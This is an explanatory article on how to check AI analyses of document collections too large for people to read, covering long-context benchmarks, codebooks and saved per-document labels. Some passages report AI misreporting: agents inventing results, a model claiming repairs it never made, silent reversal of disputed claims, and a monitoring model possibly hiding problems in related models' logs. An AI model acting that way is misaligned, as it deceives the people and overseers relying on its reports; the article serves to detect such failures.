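# How to check an AI's analysis of data too large for people to read

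## What can be wrong with an analysis whose sources nobody has read

Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, process text far faster than people do. Companies, newsrooms and government departments now use them to find out what is in large collections of documents that nobody has time to read. The UK government's *Ground-breaking use of AI saves taxpayers’ money and delivers greater government efficiency* reports that a government tool called Consult sorted more than 50,000 responses to a review of the water industry into themes in about two hours, for £240, and that experts then spent 22 hours checking the results. The Department for Transport's *AI Consultation Analysis Tool evaluation* compares a similar tool with people who had not seen its output. Councils have the same problem on a smaller scale. In MHCLG Digital's *Using AI to support faster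 local plan consultation analysis* (2026), a planning officer in Greenwich describes having three months to process 3,000 comments and revise the borough's plan.

A determined person could still read three thousand comments, but not the records in a case that Sloan (2026) describes in *Slop-vestigation and the digital pantograph*. Investigators of a security incident had about 1.2 million messages and 1,300 very long activity logs from AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks on their own), and used other AIs to read them. One of the investigators, Ryan Greenblatt, found the results often "missing key details, wrong, overconfident, or really hard to understand". Nobody could check the summaries in the usual way, by reading the material they summarised, because there was too much of it.

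The example used throughout is invented. A company has 200,000 customer complaints and asks an AI to analyse them. The AI reports that 12% concern billing errors, up from 8% a year earlier; that no complaint mentions a death; and that anger at a new app explains the rise. It quotes five complaints, all vivid and relevant. Nobody at the company has read more than a few dozen of the complaints, and the managers must decide whether to withdraw the app.

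### How the AI gets through the documents

The 200,000 complaints are the corpus, the whole collection under analysis. A model takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and its context window is the number of tokens it can take in at once. If the complaints average 150 words each, the corpus contains 30 million words, or around 40 million tokens. That is more than the AI can take in at once, so it has to work through the corpus in pieces or leave most of it out.

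Retrieval leaves out most of the corpus. Software searches for a few passages that look relevant and gives the model only those. In *ReadingMachine*, which describes a system for reading whole collections, Morrissey (2026) points out that the model then has no information about what the search excluded. The alternative is to put the same question to every complaint and record each answer as a per-document label, such as "concerns a billing error: yes". People or models assign the labels using a codebook, a set of written definitions and rules for borderline cases, such as whether a customer who resents a correct bill has reported a billing error.

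Precision is the share of flagged documents that belong in the category. Recall is the share of documents in the category that the AI flagged. The reported 12% means the AI flagged 24,000 complaints. Suppose 21,600 of those really concern billing errors, and the AI missed another 5,400. Precision is then 90%, recall is 80%, and the true share is 13.5%. Overall accuracy, the share of all labels that are right, can be high even when the AI makes many such errors. In the same corpus, an AI that answered "no" to every complaint would be right 86.5% of the time.

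People can estimate these numbers by reading a random sample, which is a set of documents picked by chance, each equally likely to be chosen. The estimate comes with a confidence interval, a range computed by a method that captures the true value a stated share of the time, usually 95%. If people read 400 complaints picked at random and find 48 about billing errors, the estimate is 12% and the interval runs from roughly 9% to 15%.

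### Faithful, true and complete

An analysis is faithful if the corpus as a whole supports what it states, whether or not those statements are true of the outside world. *The Gray Zone of Faithfulness* (2025) counts a sentence as fabricated if it does not contradict the source document but is not supported by it, either alone or combined with knowledge of the world. This definition leaves a separate group of sentences that are correct but depend on outside knowledge for support. Such sentences are common in good human writing. In *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (2026), human summaries of science news scored worse when checkers could consult only the source and recovered when checkers could also consult the web, mostly because the writers had added legitimate background. A reader who wants to know what customers wrote should still count such additions as errors.

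Models also fail in the other direction, by altering what a document says because they reject it as false. *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (Zahraei, Singh and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 940 pairs of short documents. The documents in each pair shared a template, but one asserted a claim that models accept and the other a claim that they reject. Claude Sonnet 4.6, a model from earlier in 2026, faithfully reported about 99% of the documents with accepted claims and 66.7% of those with rejected claims. Many of its failures on sensitive subjects were open refusals, which a reader would notice. Another model, a version of Tulu 3, reversed the claim without saying so in 46.9% of the documents about safety or social bias. When the models neither firmly accepted nor firmly rejected a claim, the gap nearly vanished. Models should therefore report most billing complaints faithfully, but they might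 alter a complaint that the company's router gave a child headaches. The test documents imitated institutional reports, so the rates may not apply to customers' letters.

An analysis can describe the complaints accurately and still mislead about the world. Only some customers complain, so 12% of complaints doesn't mean 12% of customers, and some who complain are mistaken about their bills. The way people complain also changes. *Social services see increase in complaints written by AI* (Lewis, 2026) reports that a Welsh council has noticed more complaints that were probably written by AI. If AI makes complaints quicker to write, the number of complaints can rise even if the number of problems doesn't.

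A faithful analysis can also be incomplete. Every sentence in the company's analysis could be correct even if it never mentions 300 complaints about overheating batteries. Small groups seem the most likely to be left out. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) tested 18 models on 3,000 opinions that Americans wrote on ten public questions, and found that the models' summaries systematically under-represented minority views.

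### Five kinds of claim

The AI's short report to the company contains five kinds of statement, and each kind needs a different check because different evidence would show it to be false.

| Kind of claim | In the example | What would show it false | What evidence is enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existence | Some customers say the app charged them twice | Reading every complaint and finding none | One genuine complaint, read in full |
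| Count or share | 12% concern billing errors | A random sample whose interval excludes 12% | Human labels on a random sample, with an interval narrow enough for the decision |
| Trend or comparison | Up from 8% a year earlier | No rise once the same method covers both years | A random sample from each year, under one codebook |
| Absence | No complaint mentions a death | One complaint that does | A search of what the AI set aside, with a stated limit on what could remain |
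| Theme or explanation | Anger at the app explains the rise | An equal rise among customers without the app | Tests that the explanation could have failed |

When an existence claim is wrong, the AI has usually invented or altered a quotation, or taken one out of context. Results differ between set-ups. *Can machines perform a qualitative data analysis?* (2025) traced all of an AI's quotations to the original data, though one had been shortened with an ellipsis. It contrasted this result with a study by Jowsey that reported fabricated quotations. Looking up five quotations takes minutes, so there is little reason to skip it.

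Shares are harder because they answer aggregation questions, which depend on many or all of the documents. The AI has to "find all", as *Aggregation Queries over Unstructured Text* (2026) puts it, whereas an existence claim only needs it to find one. *Structured RAG for Answering Aggregative Questions* (2025) similarly contrasts aggregation questions with those that a few retrieved passages can answer. Reading every document keeps the AI from missing any, but it can still label them wrongly. In *Generative AI for Analysts* (2025), two students checked an AI's reading of 198 randomly chosen passages from equity research and judged it accurate for about 73% of them. One dispute, over whether "COVID impact" belonged under the company or the wider economy, was a question about the codebook.

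People disagree about such cases too. Two groups of experts who sorted the water-review responses agreed with each other only 55% of the time, while Consult agreed with at least one group almost 83% of the time. Those figures are not a fair comparison, because matching either of two groups is easier than matching a particular one. The UK government also reports a fairer measure, the F1 score, which combines precision and recall. Consult does well on it, scoring 0.79 and 0.82 against the two groups, which scored 0.74 against each other. But if experts often differ over what belongs in a category, a figure such as "12%" has no fixed meaning until the codebook defines the category.

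*Using LLMs in Data Journalism Can Be Trustworthy* (2026), from IRE, an American association of investigative journalists, describes how a newspaper used an AI to pick out posts about race among 65,918 posts by Elon Musk. The newspaper compared the AI's labels with human ones on 400 posts, and they matched 93% of the time. This is the right sort of evidence for a count, but an accuracy figure alone doesn't show whether the AI flagged too many posts or too few.

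The typical error with a trend is to mistake a change in measurement for a change in what customers say. Last year's 8% may have come from a different model, or from a codebook that left out disputed refunds. The new app may have a "report a problem" button, so that customers who once complained only in private now write in. The four-point rise could also be due to chance, since with 400 complaints read from each year, it would have a margin of error of about four points.

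A single complaint is enough to refute a claim that something is absent from the corpus. The typical error here is low recall, meaning that the AI misses relevant text. For example, a search for "death" or "died" will miss a complaint from a widow who writes that she is closing "my late husband's account". Cornerstone Research's *LLM-Driven Document Analysis Validates Results*, a consultancy's account of its own work, reports such a claim. An AI searched more than 100,000 paragraphs for evidence of a relationship between companies and flagged 15 items for people to read. The consultancy concluded that the evidence supported the view that no relationship existed. Reading the 15 items tests the AI's precision, but people would have to check the paragraphs it did not flag to find out whether it missed any evidence.

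Explanations need the most evidence. "Anger at a new app explains the rise" is true only if the rise is real and anger at the app caused it. Thousands of complaints might mention both the app and a wrong bill even if the real cause is a price change in the same month. The usual error is a plausible explanation that fits the documents the AI happened to cite. If the app is the cause, billing complaints should have risen after its release and mainly among its users. Checking that may require the company's records, since many customers will not mention whether they use the app.

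### Why good writing is no evidence

The five quotations are the most persuasive part of the AI's report, but they provide almost no evidence that the 12% figure is right. The AI could have found five equally vivid ones whether the true share was 1%, 12% or 30%, because even 1% would be 2,000 billing complaints.

Readers find this hard to act on. Scherr, Müller and Fast (2013), in *Do Third-Person Perceptions Amplify Exemplification Effects?*, showed 112 students a mock web page on which one student described a professor as helpful or unhelpful and reported what the other 13 students thought. The participants then judged what students in general thought of the professor. The writer's own view affected those judgments much more than the count of the other 13 did (an effect size of 0.71 against 0.11, on a scale from 0 to 1). Citations are similarly persuasive. In an experiment with 303 people,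 Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, found that readers trusted answers more when they had citations, even random ones, though they trusted answers with random citations less than those with relevant ones. Readers checked the citations on fewer than 10% of the answers that had any.

Readers can't judge an analysis by its fluency any more than by its quotations. According to *Capital Markets LLM Reliability Score (CM-LRS)* (2026), models learn in training to produce coherent prose, and they tend to fill gaps in the evidence with something plausible instead of flagging them. Errors can also enter before the final model starts writing, because large analyses often have one AI summarise documents for another. In *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, Yang, Song and colleagues (2026) planted a false headline claim in such summaries. Across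 14 models, the main AI repeated the claim in its final answer in 40.1% of cases on average. The models rarely warned the reader of a conflict, even when their written reasoning had questioned the information.

An analysis can omit material without any sign of it in the text. When Morrissey ran 152 documents through the system, repeated rewriting dropped about a third of the citations from the final text, and only a comparison with the list of sources could reveal the loss. At another stage, the model sometimes reported repairs it had not made.

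If a reader checks a few statements and finds them sound, that is evidence about the whole text but not a guarantee, according to *More Claims, Less Evidence* (2026). The evidence gets weaker as the text gets longer if the number of checks stays the same. It also matters which statements the reader checks. Five verified quotations support five claims that something occurs in the data, but they don't support claims about how common it is, how it is changing, what is absent or why it happens.

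### The order of the checks

It makes sense to check in the order in which errors enter. The first decision is how the analyst, the AI that produces the analysis, will read the corpus, because a method that skips most of the complaints cannot support a figure for all of them. The next step is to fix the codebook and record a label for every complaint, so that people can check the labels. They can then label a random sample themselves to correct the 12% figure, and search the unflagged complaints for deaths and anything else the AI missed. Citations and quotations come next. The trend and the story about the app come last, because they are hardly worth testing while the totals they depend on are in doubt.

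A second AI can do some of this checking if people have tested it too. All of these steps get harder if the analyst might have reason to mislead. Sloan raises the possibility that a model reading the logs of related models could falsely report that it found no problems, and a check against that can't rely on the model's honesty.

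## What tests of long-context reading show about whole-collection questions

Some models can take in a million tokens at once, enough for about 5,000 of the company's complaints. Many of the test scores that developers publish for long inputs measure whether a model can find something in the text. Models score much lower on tests that require counting, so a score of 95% for finding something doesn't mean a model can count billing complaints about as well.

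### Finding one sentence

The needle-in-a-haystack test began as a simple check on long context windows. Testers insert a sentence at a chosen depth in a long run of unrelated essays and ask the model for the fact in it. Later tests made the search harder. In *Lost in the Middle* (2024), Liu and colleagues moved the passage that held the answer and found that models of the time missed it more often in the middle of the input than near either end. In NoLiMa (2025), Modarressi and colleagues removed most of the wording shared by the question and the planted sentence, so that models could not find the sentence by matching words. The widow's complaint about her late husband's account is hard to find for the same reason.

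Eight of the thirteen tasks in RULER (Hsieh et al., 2024) are needle searches. The others include tracing a value through a chain of assignments and naming the most common words in a long list. A model can have a high average across the thirteen tasks and still do badly on some of them. In *Trained Agentic Context Management*, Sandlund (2026) trained a small model to read long texts in pieces. With texts of 320,000 tokens, the model found every needle and averaged 86% across RULER, but it scored 18% on the common-words task.

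Sandlund also tested GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model from earlier in 2026, on both RULER and Oolong, a newer test with questions about whole inputs. On RULER, the model scored between 93% and 95% at every length from 10,000 to 320,000 tokens. On Oolong, where guessing would score roughly 20%, its score fell from 72% to 48% over the same range. *SCOUT* (2026) says near-perfect needle scores create an "illusion" that models have mastered long inputs.

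Exact counting gets harder as the number of items grows, partly because a model has to find every item and each search can fail. *Targeted Retrieval, Compact Representations* (2026) assumes that each search fails independently with probability γ, so the probability of counting N items correctly is about (1 − γ)^N. A model that misses one item in a hundred would find a single item 99% of the time, but it would count 20 items correctly 82% of the time and 100 items correctly 37% of the time. The paper's experiments covered counts of up to 20 in passages of 1,000 to 20,000 tokens. Letting models reason in writing before they answered raised accuracy by 28 to 63 percentage points, but accuracy still fell as the passages got longer.

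The company doesn't need an exact count, though. If the AI missed 1% of the billing complaints at random, a true share of 12% would come out as 11.9%, which is close enough for decisions about the app. Misses matter more when they are frequent or clustered, for example in the middle of a long input or among complaints that never use the word "bill".

Counting can also break down long before the context window is full. On the bare counting task in *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (2026), the median model could count reliably only up to 0.045% of its advertised window. In a million-token window, that would be 450 tokens, or about two complaints.

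### Oolong: counting texts that the model must first classify

*Oolong* (Bertsch, Pratapa and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to the company's problem. Half of the test uses texts from ten existing collections of short, labeled texts, including text messages (spam or not), app reviews (positive or negative) and news items (sorted by topic). The researchers joined the texts into inputs of 1,000 to 4 million tokens, gave each text a date and a user number, and left out the labels. The model has to work out the labels itself and then answer a question about the whole input.

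Counting questions are about totals, such as how many messages are spam or which label is most common. User questions restrict the count to particular people. Timeline questions compare periods, such as the months before and after a date. In the company's report, "12% concern billing errors" answers a counting question and "up from 8%" answers a timeline question.

Oolong scores most answers as right or wrong, but it gives a numerical answer partial credit of 0.75 to the power of the error. A count scores 0.75 if it is off by 1, 0.42 if it is off by 3, and 0.06 if it is off by 10. The penalty is the same however large the correct count is. An input of 128,000 tokens holds about 1,400 news items. If 350 of them are about sport and the model answers 340, it scores only 0.06, even though its share, 24%, is within a percentage point of the true 25%. A low Oolong score therefore doesn't prove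 that a model's percentages are far off.

The scores still fall steeply with length. At 8,000 tokens, Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 91% and OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 86%. At 128,000 tokens, GPT-5 scored 46% and Gemini 3 Pro scored 62%, the only score above 50%.

Wrong labels explain little of this. When Bertsch and colleagues gave four models the correct label for every text, leaving them only to select and add up, scores rose by between 0.8 and 10.9 points. The gain was not consistently larger for longer inputs. The models could recognise a spam message but could not keep an accurate tally across a thousand messages. This is a strong argument for having the AI label each complaint separately and using ordinary software to add up the labels. The results don't show that complaints are easy to label, because the researchers chose tasks that people find simple and removed any text that two screening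 models both got wrong.

Some models ran out of room before they reached an answer. DeepSeek-R1 seemed to try to label every text in its written reasoning, and 56% of its attempts ended without an answer. With inputs of 256,000 tokens, Gemini 2.5 Pro hit its output limit on 64% of questions, although those inputs filled only a quarter of its context window. A higher reasoning setting helped GPT-5-nano, a small OpenAI model, with short inputs but made little difference beyond 64,000 tokens.

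Other models refused many of the questions. With inputs of 256,000 tokens, GPT-5.2 attempted 32% of the questions and got 53% of those right, while the older GPT-5 attempted 83% and got 45% of those right. GPT-5 scored higher, but it also gave wrong answers to about 46% of all the questions, compared with about 15% for GPT-5.2. Wrong answers are harder for a user to notice than refusals.

The other half of Oolong uses transcripts of *Critical Role*, a show in which people play Dungeons & Dragons for four or five hours an episode. Fans had counted the dice rolls and spells by hand, so Bertsch and colleagues could check models' answers against those counts. The transcripts don't divide neatly into separate items, because the players may discuss one spell for many turns, return to it much later or revise what happened. GPT-5 scored 59% on single episodes and 37% on sets of three. Long agent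 logs and email threads are probably more like these transcripts than like a pile of complaints.

### CorpusQA and the failure of retrieval

*CorpusQA* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests larger collections of longer documents. A typical question is how many companies in a set of financial reports generated more cash from financing than from operations. To get correct answers without having people read millions of tokens, the researchers had three models extract the figures from each document several times, and kept a value only if a clear majority of the extractions agreed. They then put the values in a table, translated each question into a database query and ran it. People checked 1,000 extracted records in each of two subject areas and agreed with 94% in one and 99% in the other. Other reviewers then rechecked the disputed records and judged the models' values correct in every case.

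The tested models see the original documents but not the table. At 128,000 tokens, GPT-5 scored 82% and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 80%. Lu and colleagues also ran Gemini 2.5 Pro in two other ways and on larger collections.

| How Gemini 2.5 Pro read the documents | 128,000 tokens | 1 million | 4 million | 10 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All at once | 80% | 51% | too long | too long |
| Memory agent | 68% | 45% | 22% | 11% |
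| Retrieval | 56% | 17% | 2% | 1% |

The memory agent reads the collection one piece at a time, rewrites its notes after each piece, and answers from the notes alone. Because the notes have a fixed size, they leave out more as the collection grows.

Retrieval has a more basic problem because the software gives the model only a limited number of passages. In several of the largest tests, it gave the model fewer passages than there were documents, which made an accurate answer impossible. Similarly, if the software picks the 100 complaints that best match "billing error", the model sees 0.05% of the collection and can't tell how many other complaints are about billing errors.

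AGGBench, the test in *Aggregation Queries over Unstructured Text*, measures how much of the relevant evidence reaches the model. Its questions include how many data sets in a collection of research papers serve a certain purpose. Only about 1% of the passages contain evidence for any of the questions. With GPT-4o-mini, an old and small model, ordinary retrieval found 0.8% of the evidence, and the best of the more elaborate existing systems found 9%. A method designed for the test filters the whole collection in rounds and can bring back passages it has discarded. It found 21% with GPT-4o-mini and 49% with the newer Gemini 3 Flash.

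A plausible total is poor evidence that a model has read the material. In the same experiment, GPT-4o-mini's counts were off by an average of 53% of the true count with ordinary retrieval and 86% with the method that found far more evidence. The true counts were never more than 29, so a model that had seen almost nothing could come fairly close by guessing a small number.

Retrieval falls short even with a stronger model. Bertsch and colleagues gave GPT-5 a search tool, the ability to run code and up to five steps to answer questions about *Critical Role*. It scored 16 points lower than when it read the whole episode.

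### Scores of newer models

All the results in the CorpusQA table come from a 2025 model, and models have improved since. Artificial Analysis (2025), a company that tests AI models, launched AA-LCR, whose questions require comparing several documents, such as company reports or government consultations. The best model at the time scored 69%. On the current version, *AA-LCR v1.1*, Kimi K3 leads with 88.7%. But the test's inputs are only 10,000 to 100,000 tokens long, so the longest is about the length of 500 complaints.

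In Artificial Analysis' *MLCR-AA*, the best models seldom contradict a record, but they often leave out part of what the answer needs. The benchmark tests models from late 2026 on long, fragmented medical records like those insurance reviewers work through. The highest accuracy score is 98.9%, by GPT-6.2 Sol, but the highest completeness score is only 64.8%, by Claude Sonnet 5.5. Claude Fable 5.2 has the best overall result, but only 43.9% of its answers were both complete and consistent with the record.

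Newer models with better tools have regained much of the accuracy that earlier models lost on CorpusQA's million-token questions. In *Realize What Matters*, Theologitis, Light and colleagues (2026) put the documents in a folder and gave the questions to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. It answered 67% correctly with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 70% with Claude Sonnet 5. Gemini 2.5 Pro had answered 51% correctly by reading everything at once, though the comparison is rough because different AIs judged the two sets of answers.

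### Reading in pieces

An agent such as Claude Code can search the files, open parts of them and write small programs, so it never needs the whole collection in its context window. Another method for reading in pieces is the recursive language model, which Zhang and colleagues proposed in 2025. The text is stored in a programming environment outside the model. The model writes code to inspect parts of the text and can call copies of itself to read them. According to Sandlund, models do better this way than when they read unaided, on both retrieval and aggregation questions. But the model has to find a good way to divide the work. When Theologitis and colleagues used a small open model this way, it scored only 27% on CorpusQA.

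Sandlund trained a small model to divide the work. The model has one tool for reading a stretch of text and another for starting a copy of itself with new instructions. To answer a counting question, it splits the text in half and gives each half to a copy, and the copies keep splitting until each piece is short enough to read. The copies then add the results together as they pass them back up. No copy handles more than 8,000 tokens. From 40,000 tokens upwards, the small model did about as well on Oolong as GPT-5.4 did with the full text, though with 30 questions at each length, a gap of ten points could easily be chance. At 320,000 tokens both scored under 50%, and the small model's mistakes in labelling and adding had built up. Larger models without this training used the tools badly. Claude Opus 4.6 started so many copies of itself that it used up $300 on a 100-question test, and still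 counted too many items.

Theologitis and colleagues had more success with a system called R3Con, which fixes the order of work in advance. A model first summarises what each document contributes to the question, then does so again using the other documents' summaries. Next it designs a table for the question and fills it in, one document at a time. Finally, a coding agent works out the answer from the table and summaries. With the same small open model, R3Con answered 71% of the CorpusQA questions, at about a quarter of the cost of Claude Code with Sonnet 5. Results ranged from 82% in finance to 41% in real estate.

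The second round of summaries matters when no single document contains the fact. Theologitis and colleagues tested this with Bram Stoker's *Dracula*, which they split into its 46 letters, diaries, newspaper cuttings and other documents. They asked how many people Dracula killed on his voyage to England and during his stay there. The answer is 13, including the captain of his ship. The captain writes in his log that he will tie his hands to the wheel, and a newspaper later reports an unnamed corpse lashed to the helm, so a reader needs both documents to know that the captain died. R3Con found all 13 victims, and none of the nine other systems in the comparison did. One of those was a memory agent that had lost the sailors' deaths from its notes before it read the evidence that Dracula was aboard. Labelling each document separately has a similar weakness. For example, someone might need to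 read two letters from the same customer together to notice a double charge.

Belcak, Muralidharan and colleagues (2026) make a more sweeping claim in *You don't need long context*. They let Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol search documents and read short extracts, with no more than 16,000 to 48,000 tokens in view at a time. On seven tests, the models did about as well as they did with the full input, or better. Opus 4.5 rose from 65% to 84% on AA-LCR, and GPT-5.6 Sol rose from 66% to 96% on RULER, with texts of 256,000 and 500,000 tokens. The 66% is hard to reconcile with the 95% that the older GPT-5.4 scored on RULER at 320,000 tokens in Sandlund's experiment, so scores on the same test evidently can depend a great deal on the set-up.

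These results don't apply to counting complaints. Belcak and colleagues found that their models mostly read about the same amount however long the documents were, and took this as a sign that the questions needed little information. That was true of their questions, but their seven tests did not include Oolong or CorpusQA. Calculating a share of all complaints takes more information as the number of complaints grows. A model that stops after reading 50 has only a small, non-random sample.

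Reading in pieces has therefore narrowed the gap but not closed it. Three in ten answers on CorpusQA are still wrong at a million tokens, and Theologitis and colleagues did not test on the larger sets because of cost. Even the largest set averages under 8 million tokens, about a fifth of the company's corpus.

### What a good retrieval score supports

If a model does well on needle tests, a user can reasonably expect it to find a plainly stated fact in text that fits in its context window. That helps with existence claims, such as the one about double charges.

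A good needle score is much weaker support for the claim that no complaint mentions a death. In the classic test, the needle stands out from the essays around it, and the model is asked about it directly. A complaint that mentions a death looks much like every other complaint, and the search may never have passed it to the model.

Needle scores are almost no help in judging how well a model measures shares and trends. The relevant scores come from counting questions on inputs as long as those the model actually read. The managers should therefore ask how the AI arrived at 12%. If the model gave the figure after reading some retrieved passages or one very long input, they should treat it as a guess. If each complaint was labeled separately and software counted the labels, errors in the total come mainly from wrong labels, and people can check the labels.

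## Setting up the analysis so that it can be checked

Whether anyone can test the 12% figure later depends on what the AI saved while it was reading. The company could have set up the work in four ways, each of which leaves a different record.

| Way of working | What it leaves | What people can test afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| One long prompt holding as many complaints as fit | The prompt and the answer | The quotations; the total only by counting again from scratch |
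| Retrieval | The search, the passages it found and the answer | Whether those passages support the answer |
| A label for every complaint, which a program counts | 200,000 labels with quotations and reasons | Any single label, the error rate in a random sample, and the sum |
| A free-running agent | A log of what it opened and ran, and any files it saved | Whether the report matches the log |

When the AI works from one long prompt, it doesn't produce a list of the 24,000 complaints that make up the 12%. If a manager later asks which complaints it counted, the AI will write a new answer, which may have little to do with how it reached the 12%. Retrieval at least leaves a list of passages, but the manager can't tell from that list what the search missed.

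Free-running agents can report numbers they never computed. In *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026) had such agents test hypotheses on tables of data. In pilot runs, some agents wrote confident reports with invented results, and others recalled a published finding instead of analysing the data. In the main experiment, another AI read the full log and code of each of 4,946 runs and rejected about a third, for invented results or for faulty methods such as estimating the wrong quantity. Anyone who uses an agent should therefore keep its code and logs, and check that the numbers in the report appear in the code's output. The company can also tell an agent to label every complaint and save the labels, which makes its work as easy to check as any other labelling.

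### Writing and testing the codebook

Labelling takes more preparation, starting with the codebook, which the model should be given in full. *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree* (2026) discusses work by Halterman and Keith, who found that giving models the codebook's text, not just a label's name, made a material difference to how validly they measured concepts such as protest.

Trained people often rely on rules that nobody wrote down. *When F1 Is Not Enough* (Tai and Li, 2026) describes a codebook for political statements about European summits. The original coders, who had trained together, reached an agreement of 0.78, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. Independent coders who, like a model, had only the published text reached about 0.43.

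Tai and Li looked for gaps of this kind in a codebook for news reports of political violence in Pakistan. A model sorted 573 reports into twelve types and did worst on "Other", mislabeling 30% of the reports in that category as "Assassination". This was partly because one rule let the model count any body with bullet wounds as an assassination, whether or not the killers had singled out the victim, and another defined "Other" as little more than whatever fitted nowhere else. Tai and Li rewrote both rules and tested them on 1,045 different reports, where the F1 score for "Other" rose from 0.43 to 0.54. They left another weak category alone because people had given near-identical reports different labels, which rewording the rules would not fix.

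The company should therefore try its codebook on a few dozen randomly chosen complaints before it labels 200,000. Two or more people label them separately, compare their answers and rewrite the rules that led to disagreements. Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, recommend a pilot like this. They had three doctoral students and 13 models label 100 texts from each of 14 political science studies. On one task with a vague codebook, clearer rules raised the students' agreement with each other from about 0.27 to 0.64. Most of the recent models also agreed more with the students, although two small, older models did worse with the longer instructions.

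Fifty random complaints would include only about six billing errors, so a pilot can expose a bad rule but can't measure accuracy. To find more hard cases, Nakamura and colleagues suggest having several models label more texts and reading the ones they disagree on, since people tend to disagree on those too. The company shouldn't estimate totals from these texts, because they are not a random sample. It shouldn't measure accuracy on the pilot complaints either, because it has fitted the rules to them.

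Some complaints stay ambiguous under any codebook. Nakamura and colleagues propose calculating a range by counting all the ambiguous texts first as "no" and then as "yes". Suppose 6,000 complaints are ambiguous, including 2,000 of the 24,000 that the AI flagged. If the other labels are right, the share is between 11% (22,000 complaints) and 14% (28,000).

### Freezing the prompt and the model

After the pilot, the company keeps the prompt, the model and its settings unchanged. A model's name may not identify the exact version. *Specification and Detection of LLM Code Smells* (2025) distinguishes a name such as "gpt-4o", which the provider can redirect to a newer version, from the name of a fixed version, such as "gpt-4o-2024-11-20". The company should use and record the name of the fixed version.

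The difference matters most for the trend. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) compared older and newer versions of models that marked essays. In all five comparisons, the two versions differed in harshness by more than chance would explain. Some newer versions were harsher and others more lenient, even among models from the same provider. The company should therefore relabel last year's complaints with this year's model and prompt before comparing the two years.

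Even a fixed version of a model can start to behave differently. According to *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026), a Claude model that Anthropic describes as fixed began refusing two of the test questions. At a low reasoning setting, it had reasoned before answering 59% of the time in June, but it later stopped doing so. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) recommends setting aside a small collection of documents at the start and relabelling it at intervals. In its example, agreement with people fell from 0.61 to 0.53 over three months, enough to trigger a warning. Such drift is a concern for a company that repeats the count every year, but much less so for one that labels everything in one day.

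Providers also retire models. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* lists January 22, 2027 as the retirement date for Claude Opus 4.5, two months after the notice to developers. After that date, anyone who labeled documents with it through Anthropic's own service won't be able to repeat the work there, so it must be possible to check the work from the saved labels alone.

### Storing the labels and counting them

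For each complaint, the company stores an identifier, the label, a supporting quotation and a short reason. One record might read: complaint 48,213; billing error, yes; "you took the March payment twice"; customer reports a duplicate charge. *Can Large Language Models Reliably Code Qualitative Humanitarian Data?* (2026) reports a researcher's advice to have the model give its reason before its label. The reason helps a reader see which rule the model may have applied, but the model could have reached the label some other way. Tai and Li treat these reasons only as supplementary information. A reader can check a "yes" quickly by looking at the quotation, but a "no" usually has no quotation to support it, so someone has to read the whole complaint.

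The company also needs a record of the run. *Informal Learning Emerges in Everyday Human-LLM Interaction* (2026), which labeled large collections of chatbot conversations, recorded the provider, the API version, the prompt version, the rules for retrying failed requests and the checks on answer format.

A program then counts the labels. Before counting, it should confirm that each of the 200,000 identifiers appears exactly once, and it should report failed requests separately. If 10,000 requests failed and the program counted the blanks as "no", it would miss about 1,200 billing complaints and report 11.4% instead of 12%.

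### What separate labels miss

Labels cover only the categories in the codebook. If no category covers battery problems, 300 complaints about overheating batteries will be marked "no" for every category and left out of the totals. An "other" label with a short description would record them.

Labelling each complaint separately also hides connections between complaints. A hundred complaints with the same wording may come from one campaign, though each looks ordinary alone. Sorting the complaints by customer or wording before labelling them helps reveal connections, but only the kinds someone has thought of. Searching for others is expensive. Morrissey had a model reread whole documents for claims that no single passage contained. This step cost about $180 of the run's $300 and produced roughly a third of all the claims, though Morrissey suspects that many of these repeated what the model had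 already found.

### Asking for code when the records are in tables

The company also has a table with each complaint's date, product and refund. For questions about the table, it should ask the AI for a program instead of an answer, and run the program again on the original file. If the same number comes out, the AI did not invent it, but the program may still be wrong.

Someone can test the program by counting the refunds in about 40 rows by hand and then running the program on the same rows. The rows should include awkward cases, such as blank dates and customers who appear twice. If the person counts seven refunds and the program counts nine, the program may be counting two of them twice. Rows chosen this way are good for finding faults, but they don't show the error rate for the whole table.

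A program can pass this test and still answer a slightly different question from the one the managers meant. Gao and Xiao (2026), in *When AI Analysts Disagree*, gave 150 coding agents the same stock market records and the same six hypotheses. The middle half of the agents' estimates of annual growth in trading volume covered a range of 10.7 percentage points. Whether an agent measured volume in dollars or in shares accounted for 95% of the variation. Among agents that made the same choice, that range was at most a quarter of a point. The company's analysis involves a similar choice between the number of complaints and the number per customer, and the code shows which one the AI picked.

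### ReadingMachine and Transect

Morrissey's ReadingMachine divides the reading into small tasks and saves the output of each. A model extracts short claims relevant to the user's questions from passages of about 3,500 characters. Software groups similar claims. The model then drafts themes from the groups, assigns every claim to a theme, and writes up each theme. Finally, it compares the text with the list of assigned claims and adds any that are missing, which Morrissey calls orphans.

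The run on 152 documents took 14 hours and produced 17,752 claims. In each of five rounds, the check flagged between 14,000 and 15,700 orphans. Morrissey deliberately made the check strict. It also flags claims that the text covers in general terms, so the count doesn't show how much the text lost. Still, an ordinary summary would provide no list of possible omissions. Each citation leads only to a document, not to the sentence behind the claim. So far, only staff at Oxfam America, the charity whose research questions guided the run, have reviewed the results. ReadingMachine also can't answer "how many" questions unless a document states the number, so it could help the company find out what customers complain about but couldn't produce the 12%.

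The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, built Transect to analyse the logs of AI agents (Pilditch, Voudouris and colleagues, *Transect*, 2026). It is closer to the labelling route. The user defines the categories before the analysis. Ordinary code extracts recorded facts, such as how many tokens each step used, and models label what the agent was doing. Each label links to the turn (one output by the agent) that it describes. Transect also records which model labelled the turn, its answer, and whether a reviewing model changed the label.

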